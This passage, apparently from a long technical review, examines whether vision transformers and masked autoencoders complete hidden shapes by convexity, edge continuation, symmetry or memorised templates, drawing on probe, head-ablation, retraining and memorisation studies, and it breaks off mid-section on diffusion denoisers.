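A more direct test is to change the head's output and observe what BEiT draws. Arnold and Gröbner multiplied the output of one head at a time by a constant α, trying several heads with values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. An α of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 switches it off, and a negative value reverses its output. When they set α to 0.3 for head 9 of layer 0, BEiT's predictions moved from the triangle to the notch, and the reconstructed pictures changed from filled triangles to darts.

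Because visual tokens have no stable meanings as words do, the researchers did not simply count how many predictions flipped. They compared BEiT's token probabilities with those of an ideal triangle and an ideal dart, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q with average R, it is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/r) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/r)

The divergence between P and Q is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. If a prediction gives black 70% and white 30%, its divergence is 0.17 from pure black and 0.49 from pure white. Taking similarity as 1 minus the divergence, the prediction is 0.83 similar to the triangle (black) and 0.51 similar to the dart (white). This measure can reflect a change in BEiT's confidence even when the most likely token stays the same.

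Weakening just one of BEiT's 144 attention heads, head 9 in the first layer, can change the completion. But the researchers chose the head and the scaling after trying many combinations, which may exaggerate the effect. Applying the same scaling to new darts and to other first-layer heads would show how unusual head 9 is. It would also help to know how well BEiT reconstructs ordinary photographs with head 9 scaled by 0.3.

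### Three reasons to fill the notch

Even if the effect is robust, the head may not encode a preference for convexity. A dart with its notch filled is a triangle, which is among the most familiar shapes. A network that matched the visible part to a stored triangle would also fill the notch, and weakening a head that helped with the match would reopen it.

The technique of finding a head by attribution and then scaling it comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The researchers gave language models prompts stating, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital. A model that relied on memory would answer "Warsaw", and one that relied on the prompt would answer "London", so the answer revealed which one the model had used. By scaling a single head, they raised the share of answers taken from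 the prompt to 88%. But with the dart, a stored triangle and a general preference for convex regions give the same answer. Yu and colleagues also caution that the head they found may have other functions, and the same could be true of BEiT's head 9.

A local cue could also fill the notch. If the hidden area were exactly the notch and each point in it took the colour of the nearest visible point, each side would colour a share of the notch proportional to its length. In the example dart, the two inner sides are each 7.2 centimetres long and border on black, while the open side is 12 centimetres long and borders on white. Black would cover 14.4/26.4 of the notch, or about 55%. Black's share is always more than half, because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. A network that only spread nearby colours would therefore favour the triangle without completing an outline.

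Head 9 is in the first layer, which makes this a serious possibility. At that layer, all hidden patches start with the same stand-in content and differ only in position. A head there can do little more than give each hidden patch a weighted mixture of the visible patches' contents. This mixture could indicate how much black is nearby, but could hardly indicate whether the pieces form a convex outline. The continuity heads that Tartaglini and Lepori found are also mostly in early layers, but they compare visible edges in neighbouring patches, and a hidden patch has no visible edges.

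The experiment also confounds convexity with colour, because the convex completion was always black and the notched one always white. A head that favoured black everywhere would have a positive attribution here, and weakening it would turn the notch white. Repeating the experiment with white darts on black would test for this, as would hiding a patch in the middle of a large black square. If BEiT painted that patch white with head 9 weakened to 0.3, the head would be carrying colour and have little to do with convexity.

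To separate convexity from stored shapes, an experimenter could hide the notch at the top of a familiar shape that is not convex, such as a heart. A network that relies on stored shapes should restore the notch, while one that favours convex regions should fill it in. Irregular shapes would allow a test of convexity without a stored shape, since their convex hulls match no familiar shape. Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge that they studied only one network and only artificial shapes, and they plan to use more natural images.

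### Figure and ground in 25 transformers

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses linear probes to study the question in a much wider range of networks. The 25 transformers included masked-image models such as BEiT and MAE, networks trained on category labels, networks trained to match images with captions, and the self-supervised DINO family. The researchers trained a probe on each layer of each network to classify single patches as figure or ground. They used photographs with one dominant object each and left out patches that straddle the object's border.

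The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to new kinds of images. A probe that had learned to detect fur or grass should fail when they replace the texture of each region at random, while one that relied on shape information should still work.

To check for simpler explanations, the researchers calculated several baselines. Objects in photographs tend to be near the centre, so one baseline used only how often a patch's position showed an object in the training photographs. For another, they trained probes on the same networks with random weights. For a third group, they started with a perfect division of the image into regions and chose the figure by its area, its overlap with the centre of the image, or the distance between its centre and the image's centre.

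Probes on the trained networks did far better than probes on networks with random weights, so the architecture alone does not explain the probes' success. The table gives the percentage of patches that the probes classified correctly. The last column gives the score of the best region rule.

| Test images | Best of 25 networks | Median | Worst | Position alone | Best region rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
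| Photographs | 98.2% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| Photographs with textures replaced | 98.6% | 95.4% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 94.4% |
| Surrounded shapes | 98.6% | 95.0% | 78.7% | 72.1% | 66.0% |
| Convex regions | 73.0% | 63.2% | 55.5% | 53.1% | 55.0% |
| Parallel stripes | 65.2% | 53.5% | 49.8% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Symmetric columns | 56.7% | 51.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 52.3% |

Replacing the textures lowered most networks' scores only slightly, so their activations must contain information about figure and ground that does not depend on texture. That information could be about shape, but it could also be about size, because the rule that used only area scored 94.4% on these images, better than 9 of the 25 networks. The objects also kept their outlines, so a network could have matched a re-textured dog to a stored dog shape.

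### Regions that resemble no object

The researchers therefore drew artificial regions with no recognisable objects, and chose their sizes and positions so that the simple rules would do badly. They filled the regions with random textures and colours and included versions with the two fillings swapped, so that a preference for black or any other filling could not produce a high score.

In the surroundedness test, each image showed a randomly generated shape on a background that enclosed it on all sides. The shapes had both convex and concave parts. Half of them were small and avoided the centre of the image, and the rest covered more than half of the image. The best network was a version of BEiT-3, which succeeded BEiT and was trained on both images and text. It classified 98.6% of the patches correctly, and even the worst network beat all the baselines.

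The convexity test divided the image in two with a parabola, and the region inside the curve counted as the figure. One region covered 20 to 30% of the image, and the convex region was equally likely to be the larger or the smaller. BEiT-3 again did best, at 73.0%, compared with 53.1% for the baseline that used position alone. Every network beat every baseline, though the worst did so by only half a percentage point.

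The preference for convex regions is therefore widespread but much weaker than the preference for surrounded ones. The probes were also overconfident. The study's cross-entropy score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the probe gave the correct label. Lower is better, and giving both labels 50% for every patch scores 0.693. Only BEiT-3's probe did better, at 0.683. The probes for the other 24 networks gave wrong labels high probabilities often enough to score worse, probably because their confidence was fitted to photographs, where the task is easy.

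A weak preference for convex regions may be no weaker than people's. In the two-region displays that Peterson and Campbell describe, people were barely above chance. The displays and task differed from those of the probe study, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but 73% is little evidence of a failure to match human vision. The order of the cues also agrees with the results of van Ham and colleagues, who found that enclosed and convex regions looked like figures and that symmetry had little effect.

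For parallelism, the figure was a winding stripe of constant width. Only two networks beat the area rule's 62.7%, so most of the scores could reflect a preference for smaller regions. In some networks, layers after the one the researchers selected favoured the stripes much more strongly, which the simple rules do not explain. For symmetry, the probes scored close to chance. A network might still use symmetry to reconstruct hidden patches without treating symmetric regions as figures.

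Masked-image models and networks trained with captions both preferred convex regions more strongly than networks trained on category labels. Learning to predict hidden patches therefore does not seem necessary for the stronger preference, which makes it less likely that the preference is specific to models trained to fill in gaps.

### Stored shapes, and early layers

These images are better evidence against the template explanation than the dart is. A region bounded by a parabola and the edge of the picture looks like no particular object, and the shapes in the surroundedness test were random, so a stored triangle, dog or boot would not help a network classify either. A network could have stored something vaguer, such as a rounded end that fits a head, a balloon or a thumb, but that would amount to the regularity that Fowlkes and colleagues measured in photographs.

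But the whole border is visible in these images, and the probe only has to label its two sides. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that a network completes a missing part of an outline convexly. The dart does test completion, but stored shapes or colour could also explain the result. Hiding the notches of irregular, randomly textured shapes would test completion while controlling for both.

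The probe results bear on Arnold and Gröbner's account of head 9. In most networks, information about figure and ground was easiest to read in the middle layers. Probes on early layers did better than chance on photographs but were around chance on the artificial images, so they had probably picked up superficial features that correlate with objects. If a first-layer head carried a general preference for convexity, the early-layer probes might be expected to show some trace of it, though the effect could be too weak for a probe to find. The BEiT models in the probe study had also received extra training with labels, so they may differ from the one that completed the darts. Still, the results are more consistent with head 9 carrying colour than convexity.

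### Whether the networks use the information

A probe trained on photographs could also create a preference that the network does not have. The labels mark which patches belong to objects, and objects in photographs tend to be convex. Suppose a network represents which side of a border bulges outwards but does not link bulging to being an object. The probe can learn a positive weight for the bulging side, and it will then favour convex regions in new images.

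The researchers trained new probes directly on the artificial images. Accuracy on convexity rose to between 88 and 98%, depending on the network. For BEiT-3, it rose from 73.0 to 97.7% on convexity and from 50.1 to 80.2% on symmetry. The activations therefore contain much information about both properties that the probes trained on photographs used only partly or not at all. On surroundedness, direct training hardly improved accuracy for the best networks. The researchers infer that convexity, symmetry and parallelism are less strongly linked to figure and ground in these networks than surroundedness is.

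These results do not show that later layers use the information, and the study does not claim that they do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that how well a probe can read information may differ greatly from how much the model uses it. Huang and Chang trained a transformer to count simple shapes, then copied the activations of single patches from one image into another to see whether the answer changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from a shape's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying the patch's activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, but copying the activations could change the answer from 1 to 2.

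One way to go further is to remove from the activations exactly what a probe reads. If **w** is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and **h** is a patch's activations, then

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **w**)**w**

removes the part of **h** that lies along **w** and leaves the rest unchanged. For **w** = (1, 0) and **h** = (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, did this with a probe that estimated how far away each patch of a scene was. The probe's error rose by 49 to 165%, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction usually changed it by less than 1%. But removing what a probe reads is bound to harm that probe. To find out whether the network uses the information, an experimenter has to measure the network's own output.

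An experimenter could run such a test on the BEiT model that completes darts. They would train a figure-ground probe on the model's layers, remove the probe's direction from the activations of the hidden patches, and let the model finish its prediction. If the notch then stayed open but BEiT still correctly filled a gap in the middle of a solid shape, the model's convex completions would depend on the information the probe detects.

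## Masked autoencoders retrained on images without coherent objects

A masked autoencoder predicts the hidden part of an image as pixels, not as the visual tokens that BEiT uses, so an experimenter can see directly what it draws there. Tianqin Li's group at Carnegie Mellon University has studied completion through such drawings, and has retrained a network on scrambled photographs to find out what its completions depend on. (A different Li led the study of object binding in DINOv2.)

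In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) first looked for completion in an attention head's activations for every patch of a Kanizsa triangle. They reduced each patch's activations to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and displayed the numbers as red, green and blue. Patches with similar activations therefore have similar colours. When the notches lined up, the triangle had a different colour from its surroundings, although both are blank in the image. No triangle appeared when the notches were misaligned.

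They also tried a dotted curve, and the blank patches between the dots had nearly the same colour as the patches with dots. This result goes beyond the continuity heads that Tartaglini and Lepori found, which link patches whose edges touch. But the evidence consists of a few drawings and selected heads, and activity spreading from each dot to nearby patches could produce the same picture.

### A test of spatial layout

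Li's group suspected that a network can produce such patterns only if it registers how distant parts of an image are arranged. They measured this with the Distorted Spatial Relationship Testbench, or DiSRT. In each trial, a person or a network has to pick the odd one out of three images, one of which is a photograph. The other two are synthetic images with the photograph's textures in a scrambled layout. For a network, the researchers calculate each image's average distance from the other two,

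Dᵢ = ½ Σ (1 − sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the activations for images *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over the two other images. The image with the largest D is the network's choice. In an invented example, the photograph has similarities of 0.70 and 0.72 to the scrambled images, which have a similarity of 0.90 to each other. D is 0.29 for the photograph and about 0.2 for each of the others, so the network is right. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

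In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier version of the test to 32 people, who picked the photograph in 85.5% of trials. A masked autoencoder scored 93.7%, while a transformer of the same size trained on category labels scored 54.8%. The 2025 study found that training a masked autoencoder further on category labels lowers its score. In transformers trained on labels from the start, early layers scored almost 100% and later layers much less, whereas the masked autoencoders' scores changed little from layer to layer.

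A high score may require less than the test's name suggests. The two scrambled images also differ in layout, so a network that registered every layout exactly would distinguish all three images. To answer correctly, a network has to treat the scrambled images as alike, perhaps because neither shows an object or because both carry traces of the synthesis. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation between scores on this test and Gestalt-like activations.

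### What a reconstruction shows

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained these networks by hiding a random 75% of the patches in each photograph. The encoder, an ordinary vision transformer, processes only the visible patches. The decoder, a smaller transformer, receives the encoder's output and a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The training error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixels in the hidden patches only.

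A masked autoencoder's reconstruction is its output on the task it was trained for. If a contour appears in the hidden area, the network put it there. Neither a probe nor an attribution map can establish this. The reconstruction does not show how the network arrived at the contour, so the experimenter still has to vary the image or the training to find that out.

Training on squared error also makes the network predict averages. If black is 0 and white is 1, and a hidden pixel is black in 70% of similar images, the prediction with the smallest expected error is 0.3, a dark grey. A faint contour can therefore reflect a moderate estimated probability that a sharp contour is there.

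Filling a hidden gap is closer to a test of amodal completion than to a test of illusory contours, because the mask hides any evidence that the gap is empty. In an ordinary Kanizsa figure, the visible white between the discs shows that no line is there.

### Moving distant parts

In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) first hid the middle of a line. The network generally drew a coherent line between the visible pieces when they lay on one straight line, but often drew something blurred or displaced when they were parallel and offset sideways. This result fits good continuation, but the network could have produced it from the two nearest pieces alone.

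The next experiments kept everything near the hidden area the same and changed only distant parts of the image. In one, a program drew dots, each 12 pixels across, arranged symmetrically about a vertical line. The researchers hid one dot and moved its visible mirror image up or down by 6 or 12 pixels. The dot that the network drew moved up and down with the mirror image. It became fainter when the researchers removed the mirror image or disrupted the symmetry of the other dots.

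A local cue cannot explain this, because the visible surroundings of the hidden dot never changed. A fixed template also explains it poorly, because each dot in a template has a set place. Moving the mirror image by 6 pixels should therefore worsen the match, and the network should either draw a fainter dot in the old place or switch to another template. To follow the mirror image through all its positions, the network would need a separate template for each one.

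The network may not be using mirror symmetry, though. When a dot moves up, its reflection and a copy shifted sideways both move up. Moving the visible dot away from the mirror line would distinguish them, since a reflection would move the opposite way and a shifted copy would move with the dot. The near-chance probe results on symmetry do not settle this, because they concerned only figure and ground.

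In another experiment, the researchers hid one segment of a broken contour. They kept its two neighbours fixed and rotated five segments farther away about their centres, by 15 to 90 degrees. The segment that the network drew looked most like a piece of contour when all the segments were aligned, and several of the rotations made it weaker or more blurred. This again counts against the local-cue account. It is weaker evidence about templates, because a stored long line would also match the display less well after the rotations. The network's predictions might also just become less certain when an image is more disordered. Rotating five segments that do not belong to the contour would test that.

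A third display was an irregular outline with a hidden stretch 96 pixels (six patches) long. The researchers cut up to 12 more openings elsewhere in the outline, and the network still drew the missing stretch. The strength of the drawn stretch varied, but it did not consistently rise or fall with the number of openings, so there is no clear sign that completion depends on whether the rest of the outline is closed. The irregular shape is unlikely to match a stored object. This display is the best evidence in this group that the network continues edges.

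For all of these tests, the paper mainly presents example drawings, not averages over many layouts. It gives one measured comparison, from a later experiment with 40 contour displays, in which the squared error in the hidden area was 0.056 when the visible pieces were aligned and 0.082 when they were displaced.

### Scrambled photographs

To find out what the completions depend on, Li and colleagues took two copies of a masked autoencoder already trained on photographs. They trained one for 500 more passes through 100,000 photographs and the other for 500 more passes through scrambled versions of the same photographs.

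They call the scrambled images texforms, a term from brain research. *Mid-level Feature Differences Support Early Animacy and Object Size Distinctions* (Wang, Janini and Konkle, 2022) describes the original texforms as unrecognisable images that preserve some texture and coarse form but obscure clear contours and explicit shape.

Li's group followed the procedure that Wen and colleagues had used for the odd-one-out test. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image matches the photograph in certain correlations between the filters of a VGG network. For filters *i* and *j* in one layer, with activations A(x) at position *x*, the quantity to match is

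Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ Aᵢ(x)Aⱼ(x)

If one filter responds to fur with strengths of 1, 0 and 2 at three positions, and another responds to dark edges with strengths of 0, 1 and 1, then G is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. Rearranging the three positions leaves the sum unchanged, so the procedure preserves which features occur together but not where they occur. Filters in deeper layers cover larger areas, so a small piece such as an eye may survive, but the outline of the whole animal does not.

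Wen and colleagues needed about 55 seconds to make one image in the usual 100 steps, so for large training sets they stopped after 10 steps. If the 2026 study did the same, its texforms may also have lacked some of the fine detail of photographs.

### Curved Kanizsa squares

Li and colleagues tested both copies on Kanizsa squares whose sides were straight, bulged outwards or bent inwards. They used four disc sizes and five levels of curvature, always with 48 pixels between neighbouring discs, and hid the gaps. Software then detected edges in the reconstructions and compared them with the curve that the visible edges implied.

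Their main score, boundary F1, combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of detected edge pixels that lie within 2 pixels of the target curve. Recall (R) is the share of the target curve that has a detected edge within 2 pixels. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, if a network covers 80% of the target curve but half of its edge pixels fall elsewhere, it scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62.

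Averaged over the 20 figures, F1 was 0.516 for the network retrained on photographs and 0.263 for the one retrained on texforms. The average distance between drawn and target edges was 4.1 pixels for the first network and 6.3 for the second. The contrast across the target curve fell even more, from 0.152 to 0.043.

For one disc size, the paper also gives the recall for each curvature. The sides of these squares were 108 pixels long.

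| Shape of the sides | Retrained on photographs | Retrained on texforms |
|---|---|---|
| Bent inwards by 18 pixels | 100% | 54.5% |
| Bent inwards by 9 pixels | 76.7% | 56.2% |
| Straight | 100% | 100% |
| Bulging by 9 pixels | 100% | 64.2% |
| Bulging by 18 pixels | 100% | 31.2% |

The network retrained on photographs evidently did not just draw a stored square, because a straight side on the most strongly bulging figure would lie 15 to 18 pixels from the target in the middle of the gap and have zero recall. Some of the network's high recall values overstate its performance, since recall ignores extra edges and the network drew many of them in the figure with the deepest inward bend. Its average F1, which penalizes extra edges, was about 0.5.

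The texform network had mostly lost the ability to draw curved edges, but it still drew straight sides where they belonged, so the retraining had not destroyed its ability to draw edges in artificial images.

In the same figures, the visible share of each straight side rises from 50% with the smallest discs to 64% with the largest. People see a stronger contour when that share is higher. Comparing results across disc sizes would also test whether the network's contours get stronger as the share rises.

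The paper also includes a photograph of a person with part of an arm hidden. The network retrained on photographs drew a recognisable arm attached to the torso, and the texform network drew a less coherent one. A stored body shape would explain this single example at least as well as a general rule about edges would.

### A missing arm or a straight edge

In most displays, continuing the nearby edges and restoring the whole figure's symmetry give the same completion. Carrigan, Palmer and Kellman (2016), in *Differentiating Global and Local Contour Completion Using a Dot Localization Paradigm*, used two figures for which the completions differ. One is a cross with a cover where its fourth arm would be. Continuing the edges on either side of the cover gives a straight side and no arm, while symmetry gives a fourth arm. The other is a disc with round lobes, for which continuing the edges gives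 a smooth arc and symmetry gives another lobe.

In the flashed-dot experiments on hidden boundaries, people told to continue the edges located the boundary to within about 5 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) for the cross and 8 for the lobed disc. People told to complete the figure symmetrically were uncertain by about 35 arcminutes for the cross and 30 for the disc, and their answers differed far more from person to person. The competing local completion did not cause this uncertainty, since people were still uncertain by 17 to 23 arcminutes with two other figures whose visible edges were not relatable.

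Li and colleagues made 72 versions of each figure, varying its size, its rotation, the width of the hidden area, and whether it was dark on light or light on dark. The last of these prevents a preference for black from affecting the result, as it might have in BEiT's darts. They then measured the squared error between each reconstruction and the two possible completions. From those errors one can calculate a preference score,

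P = (E[local] − E[global]) / (E[local] + E[global])

which is 1 when the reconstruction matches the symmetric completion exactly, and −1 when it matches the continued edges. For the original network and the cross, it is (0.2245 − 0.0496) / (0.2245 + 0.0496) = 0.64. The last column of the table gives the scores worked out in this way from the average errors.

| Figure | Network | Error against continued edges | Error against symmetric completion | Preference score |
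|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Original | 0.2245 | 0.0496 | 0.64 |
| Cross | Retrained on photographs | 0.2690 | 0.0731 | 0.57 |
| Cross | Retrained on texforms | 0.0074 | 0.2468 | −0.94 |
| Lobed disc | Original | 0.0735 | 0.0504 | 0.19 |
| Lobed disc | Retrained on photographs | 0.0617 | 0.0666 | −0.04 |
| Lobed disc | Retrained on texforms | 0.0218 | 0.1224 | −0.70 |

Li and colleagues' own scores for the cross are 0.831 after retraining on photographs and −0.953 after retraining on texforms. They differ from those in the table because the researchers scored each image separately, counting only the area where the two completions differ, and then averaged the scores. The score also exaggerates moderate leanings. If the model filled that whole area with a colour 70% of the way from the background's to the arm's, P would be (0.49 − 0.09) / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.69.

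Retraining on texforms changed what the network drew. Li and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards local continuation, but the network may only have stopped drawing the arm. The local completion of the disputed area is plain background, so a network that never adds a part without direct evidence for it would leave the arm out and score close to −1, whether or not it continues edges well. The texform network got worse on the curved Kanizsa squares, where it has to continue edges to succeed.

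The comparison with people is also less direct than it looks. Everyone in the symmetric group could draw the hidden arm or lobe correctly before and after the experiment, yet they located its boundary poorly. Carrigan and colleagues attribute this to recognition from partial information. A masked autoencoder's reconstruction is more like the drawing test than the boundary task, because the network has to draw its best guess. Drawing the fourth arm is therefore no evidence that the network completes the cross by the same process that joins edges across a gap.

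### Swapping encoders and decoders

The preference for the fourth arm could be lost in the encoder, which represents the visible patches, or in the decoder, which reconstructs the hidden ones. To find out which, Li and colleagues paired each retrained network's encoder with the other's decoder and repeated the test with the cross. The table gives the average preference scores.

| | Decoder retrained on photographs | Decoder retrained on texforms |
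|---|---|---|
| Encoder retrained on photographs | 0.831 | −0.589 |
| Encoder retrained on texforms | −0.974 | −0.953 |

Only the pair with both halves retrained on photographs restored the arm on average. The researchers infer that both halves contribute, but note that the two halves of a mixed pair may be incompatible. Each decoder learned to reconstruct images from its own encoder's activations, and 500 passes are enough for the two encoders to have diverged. Because a missing arm counts as a preference for continued edges, any mismatch that keeps the decoder from drawing one would produce a negative score. Swapping halves between two networks retrained on photographs in separate runs would measure how much a mismatch alone lowers the score.

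### Switching off decoder heads

The decoder has 128 attention heads, and Li and colleagues looked for the ones that contour completion depends on. They tested the network retrained on photographs, using pairs of displays, one with aligned pieces and one with displaced pieces. They copied each head's activations from the aligned display into the displaced one and measured how much the error in the hidden area fell, then copied in the other direction and measured how much the error rose. They ranked the heads by the two effects combined on 24 pairs of displays and tested the ranking on 40 new pairs.

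With all heads working, the error for aligned displays was 55.96 (in thousandths). Switching off the top-ranked head raised it to 60.37, the top four to 70.15, and the top 32 to 80.68. Displaced pieces gave an error of 81.69 with all heads working, so switching off the top 32 heads removed nearly all the benefit of alignment, and switching off the top four removed more than half.

However, 32 heads are a quarter of the decoder's heads, and the researchers acknowledge that removing them may harm reconstruction in general. Switching off the same heads for displaced pieces, as in Tartaglini and Lepori's selectivity test, would test for this general harm.

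For the curved Kanizsa squares, removing the ranked heads generally did more damage than removing random heads. But the researchers had ranked the heads on the same 16 figures they used for this comparison, which favours the ranked heads.

They also switched off each head separately in three tasks and compared the 16 most important heads for each task. The two accuracy measures for Kanizsa squares, F1 and distance, had 15 of their top 16 heads in common. The top 16 for the contour displays had none in common with either of these measures and two in common with the preference for symmetric completion. Two random sets of 16 from 128 heads would share two on average, so the rankings for different tasks look unrelated.

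If the network had one general mechanism for continuing edges, the same heads should matter for broken contours and for Kanizsa squares. The lack of overlap is some evidence against such a mechanism, but the tasks also differ in their hidden areas and scoring. Single heads also have small effects, so part of the disagreement may be noise. Ranking the heads twice for the same task, on separate halves of the images, would show how much agreement is possible. A shared mechanism could also lie in the encoder, where the researchers found a head that linked separate patches along an interrupted line, though they present only one example.

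### Objects and long contours disappear together

Li and colleagues conclude that a network learns Gestalt-like completion from the structure of natural scenes. They do not discuss another explanation, stored shapes, which accounts for the effect of the retraining about as well. Scrambling a photograph of a dog destroys both the dog's outline and the long smooth contours and symmetric arrangements that dogs share with other objects. Training Inception on noise or shuffled pixels had the same weakness.

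The results for the cross even provide weak evidence for templates. A cross is a familiar shape, and a network that restores its fourth arm may be matching it to a stored one. A general rule of symmetry should apply just as well to the lobed disc, but the original network's preference was much weaker for the disc (0.19 against 0.64) and vanished after more training on photographs. However, the two figures also differ in geometry, and continuing the edges of the lobed disc produces part of a circle, which is also a familiar shape. Random shapes with mirror symmetry would be a better test, since a network could restore a hidden bump on one side only by using its counterpart on the other.

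The curved Kanizsa squares, however, suggest completion by geometry. A square with sides bent inwards is not a common object, yet the network retrained on photographs still followed its curves, if untidily. So the paper may have measured both a geometric regularity that continues edges and something closer to a template that adds the missing arm, and retraining on texforms would weaken each of them.

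To separate them, an experimenter could retrain the network on images of overlapping, irregular blobs filled with natural textures, which would contain long smooth contours and covered edges but no recognisable objects. After this training, the network should still complete the curved squares if it relies on geometric regularities. If it relies on stored objects, its completions should weaken as much as they did with texforms.

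Each kind of retraining was also run only once, and the reported spreads reflect differences between test images, not between networks. The change on the cross is probably too large to be chance, because retraining on photographs moved the preference score by only 0.07, while the two retrained networks ended up 1.5 apart. The margin is smaller for the lobed disc, where retraining on photographs moved the score by 0.23 and the two retrained networks differed by 0.66.

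Both networks also started from one that had already learned from photographs to complete images. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment therefore measures how well existing completions persist after retraining on new images, not how a network learns to make them. To study how it learns, researchers would have to control what a network learns from the beginning.

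## Networks trained on separate images: a direct test for memorised content

Tests with random blobs and paths rule out most stored shapes, but tests with photographs of dogs or bicycles do not, because a network may have learned those shapes or even trained on the test image. Researchers can check for this by training two networks from scratch on separate sets of images. If both networks infer the same thing about a hidden part of a picture, they probably rely on a regularity that the two sets share. If only one infers it, and the picture was in that network's training set, the network has probably memorised the picture.

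### Inferring an object from its background

*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes et al., 2023) applies this comparison to self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. The models studied learn to give similar activations to different crops of the same photograph. After training, a patch of water may produce activations like those of a water bird. This could be because many training photographs show birds on water, or because one photograph paired this particular patch with a black swan.

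When a model associates two parts of a training image, the researchers call this a correlation if other models, trained on similar data without that image, would probably do the same. Otherwise they call it memorisation.

They split ImageNet into three sets with no images in common and trained one model on set A and another on set B. From each test photograph in A, they cut out the largest piece of background outside the boxes around labelled objects. They then found the photographs in the third set whose activations were most similar to those of the background piece, and used their labels to infer the hidden object. They did this with both models, although only the model trained on A had seen the photograph in training. They also swapped the roles of A and B and averaged the results.

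In an invented example, the models' answers for photographs from A divide up as follows.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 22% | 18% | 40% |
| Model A wrong | 3% | 57% | 60% |

Model B's 25% measures how much can be inferred from a background through correlation. Subtracting it from model A's 40% leaves 15 percentage points for memorisation. The 18% of photographs that only model A gets right slightly overestimates memorisation, because some of those answers are lucky. Model B trained on none of the photographs, yet there are 3% that only it gets right. Model A should be lucky about as often, and subtracting that 3% from the 18% also gives 15 points.

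After training with a method called VICReg for 1,000 passes through the data, model A was right and model B wrong for more than 15% of model A's training photographs, while the reverse was true for less than 5%. Meehan and colleagues conclude that model A had memorised at least 10% of its training set. For the 1% of backgrounds where the neighbours' labels agreed most, model A was right nearly 95% of the time.

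Some cases show how specific the stored information was. Both models could infer a dam from a piece of its concrete structure. The model trained on the photograph also retrieved dams from a patch of plain water, while the other retrieved sea turtles and submarines. Another model retrieved the right species of badger, European or American, although ImageNet gives both the same label.

The usual check for overfitting, which compares a linear probe's accuracy on training and test images, did not detect this memorisation. As training went from 250 to 1,000 passes, the researchers' main memorisation score, the accuracy gap on each model's most confident fifth of answers, rose from under 10 points to over 30, while the probe's accuracy gap did not grow. A probe that is equally accurate on training and test images is therefore weak evidence that a network has memorised none of its training images.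 Memorisation was strongest in the last few layers, which researchers normally discard after training, so a stored shape might affect how a network performs its training task without showing up clearly in the layers they probe.

For contour completion, agreement between the models is evidence against the use of shapes stored from individual images, but not against the use of templates for whole categories. Two models trained on different photographs of dogs can both store the general shape of a dog, and the test would count that as correlation. The test would still suit the version of Inception trained with shuffled labels, which had to memorise individual photographs.

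### Later tests of memorisation

*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) criticises the déjà vu test because it needs labelled images from the same source as the training set, and because it depends on cropping, which some training methods don't use. The paper instead defines memorisation by a network's activations. If *f* is a network trained with image *x* and *g* is one trained without it but otherwise on the same data, the measure is

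m(x) = L(g, x) − L(f, x)

where L is the average distance between the activations for altered versions of *x*, such as crops. If the distance is 0.9 for *g* and 0.6 for *f*, the score is 0.3. Training on the image has made its altered versions look more alike to the network than they otherwise would.

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, adapted the idea to CLIP by comparing how well networks match an image to its caption when trained with and without that pair. Pairs with wrong captions had an average memorisation score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs in the same training set. This makes sense, because no regularity in the other pairs would help a network match an image to a wrong caption. The researchers also found more memorisation in CLIP's text encoder than in its image encoder.

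Unlike Meehan's, their two networks shared most of their training images and differed only in the images under test. This design would make it easier to attribute a difference in how the networks complete contours to particular photographs, because both would learn nearly the same general regularities.

Image generators allow a different test because experimenters can compare their output directly with their training images. A generator that only produces typical images will still produce some that look like training images, so a close resemblance alone doesn't show copying. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, therefore compare a generator's output with its training images and with an equal number of similar images it never trained on. They shuffle the labels "training" and "unused" many times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large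 as the real ones do. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005, because the real labelling counts as one of the 200.

Majhi and Bagchi's results also depended on what they measured. Of 24 generators that reproduced essentially none of their training images, 7 failed a test of how often the nearest real image was a training image, even with shuffled labels as the baseline. None failed when Majhi and Bagchi counted only near-duplicates. A network's outputs can thus resemble its training images more than other real images without copying any of them. In a contour test, a general resemblance to training outlines would not show that a network had stored one.

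### Denoisers trained on different faces

To generate a picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies a noise-removing network, called a denoiser. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional denoisers on 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 photographs of faces, each 80 by 80 pixels. They also removed duplicates, trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of faces, and had both denoisers in each pair generate a face from the same noise.

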